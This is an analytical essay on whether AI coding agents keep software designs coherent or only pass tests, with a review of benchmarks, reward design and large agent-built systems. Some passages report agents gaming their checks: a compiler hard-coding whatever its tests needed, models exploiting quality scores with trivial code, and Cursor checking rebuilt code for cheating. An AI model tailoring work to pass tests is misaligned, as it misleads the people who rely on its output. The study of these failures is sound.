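# Can AI systems hold architectural judgment, or only local correctness?

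## What architectural judgment is and how coding agents are tested

Coding agents are language models that write and change software with little step-by-step help from a person. They read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they judge the task done. Researchers usually measure agents by setting one well-defined programming task and running tests on the result, and the strongest agents now solve nearly all the tasks on the best-known benchmark of this kind. Real software projects last for years while their requirements shift, and each change to the code has to fit what was written earlier for other needs. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether agents can keep the design of such a project coherent over time or can only get each change to pass its own check. The answer affects how much engineering and research people can hand over to agents.

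A change is locally correct if it does what the present task and its tests require. Architectural judgment is the ability to choose, and then preserve, a structure that keeps the whole system coherent and easy to change later. Structure here means how a program divides into parts, which details of the others each part may rely on, and which conditions must stay true throughout. Engineers call these conditions invariants, such as the rule that only one component determines a document's content.

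*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A programmer has to build a tool that searches source code, and the first version only needs to handle Python files. The programmer can write the Python-specific details straight into the search routine, or can define a parser interface, meaning a fixed set of requests that the search routine can make of any language module, and then write one such module for Python. Both versions find the right lines and pass the first tests. Then the users want JavaScript and C++ as well. In the hardcoded version, the programmer must find every place that assumed Python and add a branch there, then do the same for the next language. With the parser interface, the programmer writes a new module for each language and leaves the search routine mostly alone.

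The interface is better only because the tool later had to support more languages. If it had only ever supported Python, the extra layer would have been wasted work and one more thing for a reader to understand. Architectural judgment therefore requires estimating in advance which changes are likely, which a rule like "always add an interface" can't do.

### What software engineers have meant by good structure

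Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, gave the classic account of how to use that estimate in a design. His example is a program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. A conventional design has one module per processing step, and all the modules share the same storage format. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one decision, so only the line storage module depends on how characters are stored in memory. Both designs work, but if the programmers later change how they pack characters into memory, they must alter every module of the first design and only one of the second. Parnas therefore advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each in its own module. The parser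 interface hides the choice of language in this way.

The idea of conceptual integrity comes from *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book about managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Brooks thought it better for a system to reflect one set of design ideas, even if that meant leaving out good features that do not fit, and concluded that a design must come from one mind or from very few that agree. He cites his own mistake as evidence. Ten architects offered to write the system's specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed, while the manager of 150 implementers promised to do it on time. Brooks chose the implementers, who finished three months late with a worse result. He estimated that the lack of integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's estimate from one project, and by "architecture" Brooks meant the specification of what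 the user sees, which is narrower than the modern use. Still, Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, calls conceptual integrity perhaps the book's most enduring lesson.

*Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) describes an architecture as a set of elements, the form that constrains how they relate, and the rationale behind the choice. It identifies two ways an architecture degrades: erosion, in which people violate it, and drift, in which they are merely insensitive to it. Drift breaks nothing at first, but the form becomes obscure and the system harder to adapt, which makes later violations easier to commit. Some later work, such as *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), uses "erosion" more broadly for any gap between the intended and implemented architecture. The older distinction is still useful for agents because drift can go on for a long time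 without producing a visible fault.

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that good structure depends on the programmers' understanding of the program. He called this understanding a "theory" and considered it the main product of programming. It lets programmers explain why each part of the program is as it is and how a new demand resembles what the program already does. In Naur's example, group A wrote a good compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and group B set out to extend it. Although group B had the annotated code, full documentation and written design discussions, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem at once and found easy solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice.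 After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded from this that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone. The case supports only the weaker claim that these documents were not enough for these readers. That claim still bears on coding agents, because an agent that starts with only a repository is roughly where group B would have been without group A to ask.

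### How an agent works on a repository

Most tests of coding agents follow the pattern of *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository (a project's stored code and its history), and a maintainer responsible for the project decides whether to merge it. The researchers kept merged requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), changed the project's test files, and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

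For each task the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. What it can do with them depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and memory. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organization Epoch AI, describes the plain harness Epoch AI uses. The model takes one action, such as searching the files, editing one of them or running a command, and reads the output before choosing another. After every turn the harness tells the model how much remains of its budget of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all project history later than the issue, because that history contains the human solution. The agent's edits are then scored as a patch, a list of the lines to add and remove.

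Scoring uses two groups of tests, both hidden from the agent. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and must still pass after it, to catch repairs that break something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests in this second group per task. There is no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which follows the official protocol, counts a half-finished fix, a fix that causes a new fault and a missing patch as failures.

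In one task, for example, an agent has to fix a rule in the web framework Django that wrongly accepts usernames ending in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the human fix, which replaces one end-of-text symbol with a stricter one in two places. The agent has to find those two lines in a large codebase and know what the symbols mean, but it does not have to decide where any code belongs.

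That task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers had checked them for clarity and fair tests. Most of the tasks are small changes. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the engineers thought someone familiar with the code could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. The human fixes in those two groups changed an average of 5 and 14 lines, respectively. Only three tasks had an estimate above four hours. Bug fixes made up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does, 4%. The line counts are measured, but the time estimates may be too low. When the evaluation group METR had engineers do six of the tasks, some of the supposed quick fixes took over an hour.

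In three years, agents have gone from failing nearly all such tasks to passing nearly all of them. Jimenez and colleagues found in 2023 that the best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original set. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on September 1, reports scores on the easier Verified set of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten models scored 92% or above. The models had only a command line to work with, so an elaborate harness does not explain the scores. They also did well on longer tasks. Of the 42 that engineers estimated would take one to four hours, Opus 5 solved 90% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI had already stopped reporting it in February, citing faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on the solutions.

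Brand and Denain wrote in 2025, before scores reached this level, that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories on their own. That is a fair reading, though the evidence is somewhat weaker because the models had already seen some of the solutions. The ability is substantial, since the repositories in the original benchmark average 438,000 lines across about 3,000 files and a fix has to work within that code. But the benchmark tests only single, mostly tiny changes to designs that other people had made.

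### Why tests cannot score structure

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, which are usually unlimited in number, so a patch can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Better suites miss fewer of these failures, at least in principle.

Structure poses a different problem, which more tests cannot solve. If two programs P and Q produce the same output for every possible input, they get the same score whatever inputs and expected results the testers choose. Yet P may be the search tool with Python hard-coded throughout and Q the one with the parser interface. Parnas made the same observation about his two designs, which could become the same machine code and still be "substantially different even if identical in the runnable representation". Such programs differ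 in their source code, which people have to read and change.

P and Q differ in the effort needed to make some later change r, which one could write as c(P, r) and c(Q, r). The test score includes neither quantity. Architectural judgment is then skill at keeping c low across the likely changes, before anyone knows which of them will come. Naur similarly argued that there are usually many ways to modify a program that produce the correct behavior, and that some fit the program's theory while others are "unintegrated patches".

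In practice, the separation is less clean than the algebra suggests. Tangled code leads to bugs, so an agent that ignores the structure around it will sometimes fail the older tests and score lower for a design-related reason. Some tests also call internal parts of the program by name, which constrains structure, but only by requiring the structure of the human solution. Epoch AI notes that a model might refactor code in a conceptually sound way and still fail, for instance because it renamed a method that the tests call. An evaluator can't tell from such a failure whether the new design was worse.

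Evaluators who want evidence about structure have to judge the code itself, or else demand the next change and see what it costs.

### Recognizing, producing and preserving good design

Architectural judgment covers several abilities, including recognizing a good design, producing one from a list of requirements, and preserving an existing design while adding to it. Each ability needs its own kind of test, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

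Recognition is the easiest to examine. In *SAKE*, Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026) wrote 2,154 multiple-choice questions about design patterns, architectural styles, quality attributes such as security and modifiability, and related topics, and put them to eleven models. Overall accuracy was high. Questions that connect a design choice to its expected effects on a system were consistently among the hardest, and longer prompts tended to lower accuracy on them while helping with plain recall. Santilli and colleagues treat this kind of knowledge as a precondition for good design work, not a measure of it. Their caution fits the format, because every question has four options and one undisputed answer, whereas the search tool's developer has no list of options, and whether the parser interface is the right choice depends on languages that no user has asked for yet. A quiz on general principles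 also does not test the more demanding recognition that members of Naur's group A showed when they looked at a proposed patch to a particular compiler and saw what it would ruin.

To find out whether agents produce good design, someone has to look at what they build. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel, scores the same attempts in two ways. A "basic" solve leaves design preferences out of account. A "tasteful" solve also takes in the score of a taste judge and the design preferences in a rubric written for each task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results for July 2026:

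| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |

Every model scores lower when design counts, but the size of the drop varies widely. GPT-5.5 has the highest basic solve rate of the four models and the lowest tasteful solve rate. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have nearly equal basic rates, but their tasteful rates differ by more than seven points. The two measures rank the models differently, so design quality does not simply follow from getting the code to work. How well these results measure architectural judgment depends on the judge and the rubrics, which reflect someone's current preferences. A preference for a certain style is not yet evidence that the code will be easier to change next year.

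In most of the older literature, the problem is preserving a design. Perry and Wolf's erosion and drift are failures to preserve, and so were group B's patches. Those programmers were competent and highly motivated and had a good design, but they nearly spoiled it. This kind of failure is hard to detect with a single SWE-bench task, because a 14-line patch seldom does much harm to a structure and the damage accumulates over many patches.

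It also matters whose design the agent has to preserve. Some newer benchmarks take a sequence of changes from the history of a mature project, so the agent works within a structure built by experienced people and has many examples to follow. Orlanski and colleagues object that such an agent never faces the consequences of its own early decisions. In their benchmark, the agent starts from an empty directory and then has to extend its own code as the requirements grow. An agent could plausibly do well in the first setting by imitating the existing code and do badly in the second, where it can imitate only its own earlier work. Pass rates alone may not reveal design problems in either setting because, as Orlanski and colleagues point out, they can hold steady while the code becomes harder to extend.

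## The view that agents achieve only local correctness

Some programmers expect code to decay while pass rates hold steady, because of how developers train coding agents. The software developer Mario Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, calls agents "merchants of complexity" and writes that "an agent's decisions are always local". He argues that an agent doesn't see the whole codebase or all the decisions behind it, so it duplicates existing code and adds unnecessary layers. Each mistake is small, and human programmers make the same ones, but they make them slowly and usually clean up once the code becomes painful to work with. A team that runs many agents without reading their output accumulates mistakes much faster and runs into trouble only when the next feature no longer fits.

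Kent Beck, in *Augmented Coding & Design*, compares good programming practice to breathing. The programmer inhales by adding a feature, which brings in complexity, and exhales by improving the structure so that further features stay possible. Beck says that agents, which he calls genies, only inhale, adding features without improving the structure. In *Kudzu to Garden* (2025), a conference talk, he warned that genies left alone soon use up a project's options through their "single-minded focus on features".

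Zechner admits that some of his evidence is anecdotal. The stronger case for the view is an argument about how training works.

### Why test-based rewards leave structure out

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scoring has to be automatic, so for code the program usually runs tests. Rewarding the model only if every test passes has become "a standard recipe" for training software agents, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues write in *CodeLift* (2026). For example, KAT-Coder gets the full score only if its patch passes both groups of tests, as in SWE-bench, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

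Rewarding agents for passing tests does not guarantee even local correctness. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the training collection SWE-Gym, found that about a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Better tests would catch more of these patches but still wouldn't reward good structure.

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) explains what this means in Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method. The model makes several attempts at the same task. Attempt i gets a reward R_i of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the model more or less likely to repeat that attempt according to its advantage, A_i = R_i − R̄, where R̄ is the group's average reward. Every passing attempt in the group therefore has the same advantage,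 1 − R̄, however well the code is written.

The rest of the argument is that poor structure makes later changes harder, but the episode (the attempt that training scores) ends before those changes are made. The added difficulty never lowers the reward for the attempt that caused it, so the reward doesn't train the model to avoid poor structure.

Suppose an online shop calculates the price of an order separately in the checkout page, the invoice and the refund routine. The task is to give students 10% off. Patch A adds the discount to each of the three calculations. Patch B puts the calculation and the discount in one shared function and makes the three places call it, which takes four edits. Both patches produce the same totals, so both pass every test. Later the shop raises the discount to 15%, extends it to pensioners and excludes gift cards.

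| | Edits now | Raise to 15% | Add pensioners | Exclude gift cards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Patch B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

After just one further change, B has taken five edits and A six. If no change ever came, A would have been the better choice.

Suppose the model made eight attempts at the original task, of which four produced patch A, one produced patch B and three failed. The average reward is 5/8, so every passing attempt has an advantage of 3/8. This calculation leaves out the five extra edits that A will eventually require. A also receives four times as much total reinforcement as B, because the model wrote it four times as often. Training on tests alone therefore tends to strengthen whichever passing solution the model already produced most often.

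*Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay on a programmer's blog, argues that much of the harm from poor structure remains even when an agent can make twelve edits as easily as seven, or regenerate the whole program on request. In a tangled program, the agent has to take in more code before each change, and a person has to review more code after it. Rewriting from scratch also throws away code that has survived review and real use, along with behavior that users depend on but no specification mentions.

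### Common patterns and nearby edits

The argument from rewards explains why training fails to correct bad habits, but not where they come from. Models first learn to program by predicting large amounts of existing code, much of it ordinary. Beck describes a model's code as "a degraded facsimile of the mediocre code it trained on", and Zechner also thinks agents learned bad architecture from their training data. Even a pattern that is common across thousands of projects can be wrong for a particular project.

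Holders of this view also think that agents choose the nearest edit that works. If a user reports a wrong total on an invoice, the agent corrects the invoice, although the fault may lie in a calculation that other parts of the program share. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) states that "Agents fix locally, not systemically." Zechner blames part of the problem on search, because an agent has to find existing code before it can reuse or repair it, and it finds a smaller share of the code as the codebase grows. That is a lack of knowledge about the project, though, and better search might fix it without any change in judgment.

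Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared ways of improving code quality on four models, with the same number of model calls for each technique. One technique, selection, draws several solutions and keeps the one that an automatic ranker scores highest. On measures that the ranker did not optimize, selection matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-revision, a reviewing agent and retrieval in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. The fixed benchmarks are far smaller than a real project, but the result suggests that models can often write the better version already and lack a reason to prefer it. This fits the argument from rewards better than the argument from imitation, because selection would not help much if models could only imitate mediocre code.

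### Design issues in ten generated projects

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in whole programs. They had Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, build ten projects, including a web shop, a social app and a learning platform. In a pilot study with looser prompting, projects had stopped running or developed serious logical errors as they grew, so the researchers adopted a stricter procedure. Cursor turned a project description into a list of requirements and an ordered list of features, and a researcher corrected both. Cursor then built one feature at a time, while the researcher tested each and reported faults but wrote no code. The finished projects ranged from 8,594 to 28,505 lines and averaged 16,965 lines in 114 files. Two of the researchers checked each project by hand and judged 91% of its requirements complete on average.

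Kashif and colleagues looked for design issues using two static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. CodeScene flagged 1,305 issues. The most common were duplicated code (383), methods with too many branching paths (377) and overlong methods (171), together 71% of the total. SonarQube flagged 4,805 issues, but the researchers discarded 1,612 as false alarms because they contradicted the documentation of the technology in use. The largest groups among the remaining 3,193 were breaches of framework conventions (1,128), dead or duplicated code (397) and poor error handling (333).

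One of their examples closely resembles patch A. A vocabulary app generates quizzes at three difficulty levels, and Cursor wrote six methods to do this, with about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones. Anyone who fixes a fault in the shared logic has to fix it in three places.

The counts show that software can mostly work and still contain many structural flaws. The study has no human-written projects for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents design worse than people. Kashif and colleagues cite earlier research in which duplication and poor error handling were the most common and costly problems in human code too. Orlanski and colleagues did compare agent code with code in maintained repositories, and found the agent code more eroded and verbose.

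Many of the flagged issues also have little to do with architecture. One missing check in React, a library for building web interfaces, accounts for 540 of them. The tools work mostly within single files and can miss unclear module boundaries, which matter more. The example prompts ask for features, fixes and a better-looking interface, and the researchers leave a dedicated design review to future work. The study therefore measures what an agent does by default, when nobody asks for the design work that Beck calls exhaling.

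### Rewards that include quality

The argument from rewards depends on the assumption that training scores only the test results. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) criticized such rewards for ignoring maintainability, and by 2026 some developers were training models with graders that read the code.

Dong and colleagues use a grading model that compares all the attempts at a task, inspects the repository and can run its own checks. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on suitability of approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the existing code. The scores and any serious faults determine a quality factor f_i of at most 1. The new advantage of a passing attempt is (1 − R̄) × f_i / f̄, where f̄ is the average factor among the passing attempts. This moves credit from worse patches to better ones and leaves the total unchanged. In the shop example,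 if the grader gives patch B a factor of 1 and each copy of patch A a factor of 0.85, B's advantage rises from 0.375 to about 0.43 and A's falls to about 0.36.

Dong and colleagues trained a model with 310 billion parameters both with and without the grader. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the model trained with the grader scored 62.2% when the other had fallen to 50.2%. That gap overstates the grader's benefit, since the model trained without it had scored 58.5% eight steps earlier. The model trained with the grader still peaked higher, at 63.4%. On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 gave the work of the model trained with the grader an average rating of 4.03, against 3.70 for the other model, and the grader-trained model's passing solutions had an average win rate of about 70%.

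Rewarding quality did not reduce correctness here, which is evidence against the view that agents can only learn to pass tests. But Opus 5 judged the code by the same five criteria that the training rewarded. The scores show that the model learned to satisfy those criteria, but nobody measured whether its code was easier to change later. The grader also sees only the patch, so it can only estimate how much work future changes will take.

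That guess could be wrong in the shop example. The grader counts scattered special cases as a fault, which hurts patch A, but it also counts unrelated refactoring and redundant helper functions as faults, which might hurt patch B. If it classed B as an unrequested rewrite, B's factor would be 0.2. With A's factor at 1, B's advantage would drop to about 0.09, and training would favor the worse design more strongly than tests alone do.

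In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to edit single functions and observed a related effect. Their reward multiplies a test score by a similarity score that falls as the edit grows relative to the human one. The model's edits shrank by about half, and it passed more tests on code that other models had written. However, it returned the code unchanged in about a fifth of cases, and when it renamed something, it often failed to update the places that used the old name. Penalizing large edits discourages needless rewriting, but it can also discourage changes that must be made in several places.

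The company Cosine penalizes specific faults instead. Its *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes deductions for unnecessary branching, duplication, dead code and departures from local conventions, so that the model earns less reward for copying a function than for importing it. Cosine reports that its model scored 5.6 points higher on Slop-Bench, the company's own benchmark, than Kimi K2.6, the model Cosine started from. This is a relative gain of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20 to 26 points. Because the benchmark and the penalties come from the same company, the result is weak evidence that the model improved in ways the penalties don't cover.

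Some reward models, such as *Themis* (2026), score code on several criteria. But in a review of 628 studies, Kadam found no well-documented study that used a maintainability reward model in reinforcement learning and then measured the result independently. Kadam also found that models exploit single automated quality scores, sometimes by writing trivial code.

Kadam also found that maintainability rose with general capability across thirteen current models. There would be little reason to expect this if nothing in training favored good structure. The developers of the stronger models may already reward quality. A model that has worked in thousands of other people's repositories may also learn which structures are hard to work with, even though it never has to maintain its own. If either explanation is right, the claim that training contains no pressure toward good structure is too strong.

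### Longer tasks

Developers could also put the later changes inside the episode. Suppose the shop task includes all four requests, one after another, and the agent earns the reward only if the final program passes every test. If each edit has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the twelve edits needed after patch A all succeed with probability 0.95^12, or about 54%, and the seven needed after patch B all succeed with probability 0.95^7, or about 70%. Attempts that begin with B now earn more reward on average, without anyone grading the code.

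This pressure weakens as agents become more reliable. At an error rate of 0.1% per edit, the two probabilities are 98.8% and 99.3%, so training would barely favor one design over the other. Longer tasks would then help only if they contained many more changes, or if the reward also counted the effort each change took.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports two experiments that come close to this. In one, the team trained a model on professional engineers' reactions during long working sessions with a coding assistant. The model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is weak evidence about the model's grasp of structure. Engineers could complain that an earlier design gets in the way of a new request, but 78% of the negative reactions concerned faulty execution or misunderstood requests.

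In the other experiment, agents built whole projects from a written specification. An evaluating agent divided the specification into a checklist, inspected the finished code and gave it an overall quality score. Training data that the Qwen Team selected with this evaluator worked better than randomly selected data. But the team judged the evaluator by how closely its scores agreed with the original projects' unit tests, so the evaluator may be good at recognizing working software but unable to tell which of two working designs will be easier to extend.

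### What would refute the view

To refute the claim that agents achieve only local correctness, researchers would have to measure directly how hard agents' programs are to change later. An agent and a group of experienced engineers would each build the same program from the same requirements, without knowing what changes would follow. Other programmers, who did not know who had written which version, would then make the same series of changes to both and record the time, edits and faults. If the agent's versions repeatedly required no more time or edits and led to no more faults than the engineers' versions, including on projects where the most common pattern is the wrong one, the claim would be false for that agent. Higher pass rates on single tasks would not refute it, and neither would better marks from a grader whose criteria the agent had trained on.

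The causal argument from rewards needs a stricter test, using an agent trained only on end-of-task test results. If that agent did as well as the engineers, the argument would be wrong. If only agents trained with quality graders or on long sequences of changes did as well, the argument would survive, but the limit to local correctness would result from one way of training agents and would not apply to agents in general.

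## The view that agents already show architectural judgment

The case that agents already show architectural judgment rests on whole systems they have built or redesigned. The parts of a compiler or a database have to agree on how they represent data and which parts may change it. An agent that considered only the test it was trying to pass would presumably break those agreements long before reaching 100,000 lines, yet agents have finished several programs of that size since early 2026. Lattner (2026) reviewed one of them in *The Claude C Compiler* and concluded that AI is crossing "from local code generation into global engineering participation". Chris Lattner created the LLVM compiler framework and the programming language Swift, so he knows better than most how a compiler should be structured.

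### A compiler written by sixteen agents

The program he reviewed is a compiler for the language C that Anthropic released in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it from scratch in Rust, without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

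No agent directed the others. Each worked on its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, such as one named after parsing "if" statements. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system rejected the second claim and that agent had to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the file. Every session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes on the project's state.

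Most agents took the next most obvious problem, but Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, including two that fit what Beck calls exhaling. One agent looked for duplicate code and merged it, because Carlini had noticed that models often rewrite functions that already exist. Another criticized the design from a Rust developer's point of view and restructured the code accordingly.

He also made some of the design decisions himself. He asked for a compiler that could support several kinds of processor. He also asked for an intermediate representation, a form of the program between source code and machine code, so that several optimizations could work on it. He left the details to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests whenever he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake.

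The Linux kernel is one enormous program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, a long-established free compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the bug was in the files the new compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by giving some of those back to GCC. This let different agents look for different bugs.

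Near the end of the project, new features started to break old ones. Carlini began testing each change so that agents could no longer commit code that broke existing functions. Even so, he tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations and mostly failed, because new features and fixes "frequently broke existing functionality". The agents never wrote a suitable generator for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors. The code theirs produced was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. The programs it compiles also run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

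Those late breakages look like the moment Zechner describes, when the next feature no longer fits. They might also have come from the difficulty of the remaining features, or from agents starting sessions without the knowledge gained in earlier ones. Carlini's account doesn't separate these causes. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

### What Lattner found in the code

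Anthropic published the compiler's full history, and Lattner read through it. The first major commit already laid out the basic architecture, a classic series of stages with a design document for each major subsystem. He credits the agents with maintaining that architecture across subsystems as the code grew. The intermediate representation uses concepts that any LLVM developer would recognize. Overall, he compares the compiler to a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project.

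Preserving the design this well is a real achievement. In Naur's example, the programmers who took over the compiler without group A's advice made its structure useless over about ten years. The agents also began each of their 2,000 sessions with nobody to ask about the design, and after two weeks its main structure still held. They did have an advantage over those programmers, because models had learned this design from textbooks and other compilers during training. Even an agent new to the repository started with a rough understanding of why a compiler has the stages it has.

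Lattner also criticizes the optimizer for reading back the text of the finished assembly code instead of working on the intermediate representation. This ties the optimizer to the exact way each code generator writes its instructions, so changing a code generator may break the optimizer. Carlini had asked for the intermediate representation so that optimizations could share it. The agents built one, but by Lattner's account their optimizer bypasses it. Lattner also says that the code generators are poorly factored and that the parser handles errors in a user's program badly.

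Lattner thinks the most serious flaw is that the compiler appears not to read system headers, the files in which the operating system declares the functions it offers. C programs rely on these files, which are much messier than ordinary application code. The compiler instead contains hard-coded versions of whatever its tests needed. Lattner takes this as a sign that it won't work well on programs very different from those in its test suite, and he says its reported bugs seem to support this. He thinks several of the design choices were made to pass tests rather than to solve problems in general.

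Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports a similar result from an independent check. The blogger tested the compiler on examples from his book on C. It handled many rarely used features correctly, including complex numbers and awkward rules about where a name is valid. However, it accepted many programs that a C compiler must reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same name twice in one place. He suggests that the model learned from code that compiles, which contains no such errors. Carlini's target programs contain none either, so no failed build would have shown the agents that the checks were missing.

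The review therefore partly supports both sides. Agents kept a large design coherent where its stages connected in familiar ways, which we would not expect if they were capable only of local correctness. They also took shortcuts where the tests allowed it, as the argument from training rewards predicts, and some of these shortcuts were architectural, as the optimizer shows.

### Newer and larger systems

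The compiler is now ten months old, and later projects used stronger models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran one that comes close to a controlled experiment. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that teams of agents rebuilt the database SQLite in Rust from its 835 pages of documentation. Cursor scored them with a test suite that the agents did not know existed, and its staff then checked the code for cheating and for features built only where the tests would cover them. This answers part of Lattner's complaint, because agents can't tailor a design to tests they don't know about.

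The teams consisted of planners, which divided up the work and made the design decisions but wrote no code, and workers, which wrote code and made no plans. Cursor ran the task with an old and a new version of its harness. The new one has better ways of coordinating agents, aimed at failures such as "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. In two of the configurations, a strong model planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work:

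| Planner | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64,305 lines, all tests passed | 9,908 lines, all tests passed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19,013 lines, 97% passed | 4,645 lines, all tests passed |

With Fable 5 planning, both harnesses produced a database that passed everything, but one version was six and a half times as long as the other. A third configuration, which used Grok 4.5 for both roles, shows how such extra length can arise. Under the old harness, the agents spread the program over 54 packages, three of them for the query language SQL, before Cursor stopped the run in its second hour. Under the new harness, they settled on nine packages early and never added another.

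These runs suggest that the same models can produce a sprawling or a compact design, depending on how people organize them. That is good evidence that the models can maintain a compact structure, but also that they had help doing so. A design with fewer lines of code isn't necessarily better. Cursor published the code from another run, in which Opus 4.8 worked alone. Lin says this code looks great at first glance, but that nobody has analyzed it in depth.

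Rašić (2026), in *AI is building me a web browser*, left even more of the design to agents. Since early October 2026, Claude has been writing him a browser from scratch, including the engine that runs JavaScript, and he makes no technical decisions. He names websites that should work, and when Claude asks him a technical question, he tells it to do whatever it recommends. After seven weeks the browser had about 400,000 lines of Rust, four times as many as the C compiler, plus another 500,000 lines of tests. He uses it for everyday reading, though complex web applications still don't work well in it.

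The project nearly failed in its first few days because Claude had many agents working on different features at once. They edited the same files, and Claude spent most of its effort resolving the conflicts. Rašić ordered it to finish one feature before starting the next, and he says the work has gone smoothly since. He has never read the code and couldn't judge it, because he doesn't know Rust. But he can see that, so far, new features keep arriving without breaking old ones. That roughly indicates how much effort the next change will take, which tests on a single version miss. The evidence comes from one person over less than two months, though, and he didn't record how much effort each feature took.

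A third project tested only whether agents could preserve an existing architecture. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had about 64 copies of Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The creator, who now works at Anthropic, decided that the new code should mirror the old file by file and keep the same architecture. He spent most of those days watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions. The agents did have to do some restructuring, because the Rust version is split into about 100 packages that can't have circular dependencies. They worked out where to put the code that caused circular dependencies and moved it there.

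Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks, passed on every platform. Users then found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code that controls how many file names Bun can remember. The limit fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. No test had needed that many files. Sumner's team fixed all 19 faults, a small number for a program of this size, and he reports that Bun's programmers find the new code very similar to the old. But those programmers designed the structure themselves, so the project provides little evidence about whether agents can choose a good one.

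### Redesigning a failing editor

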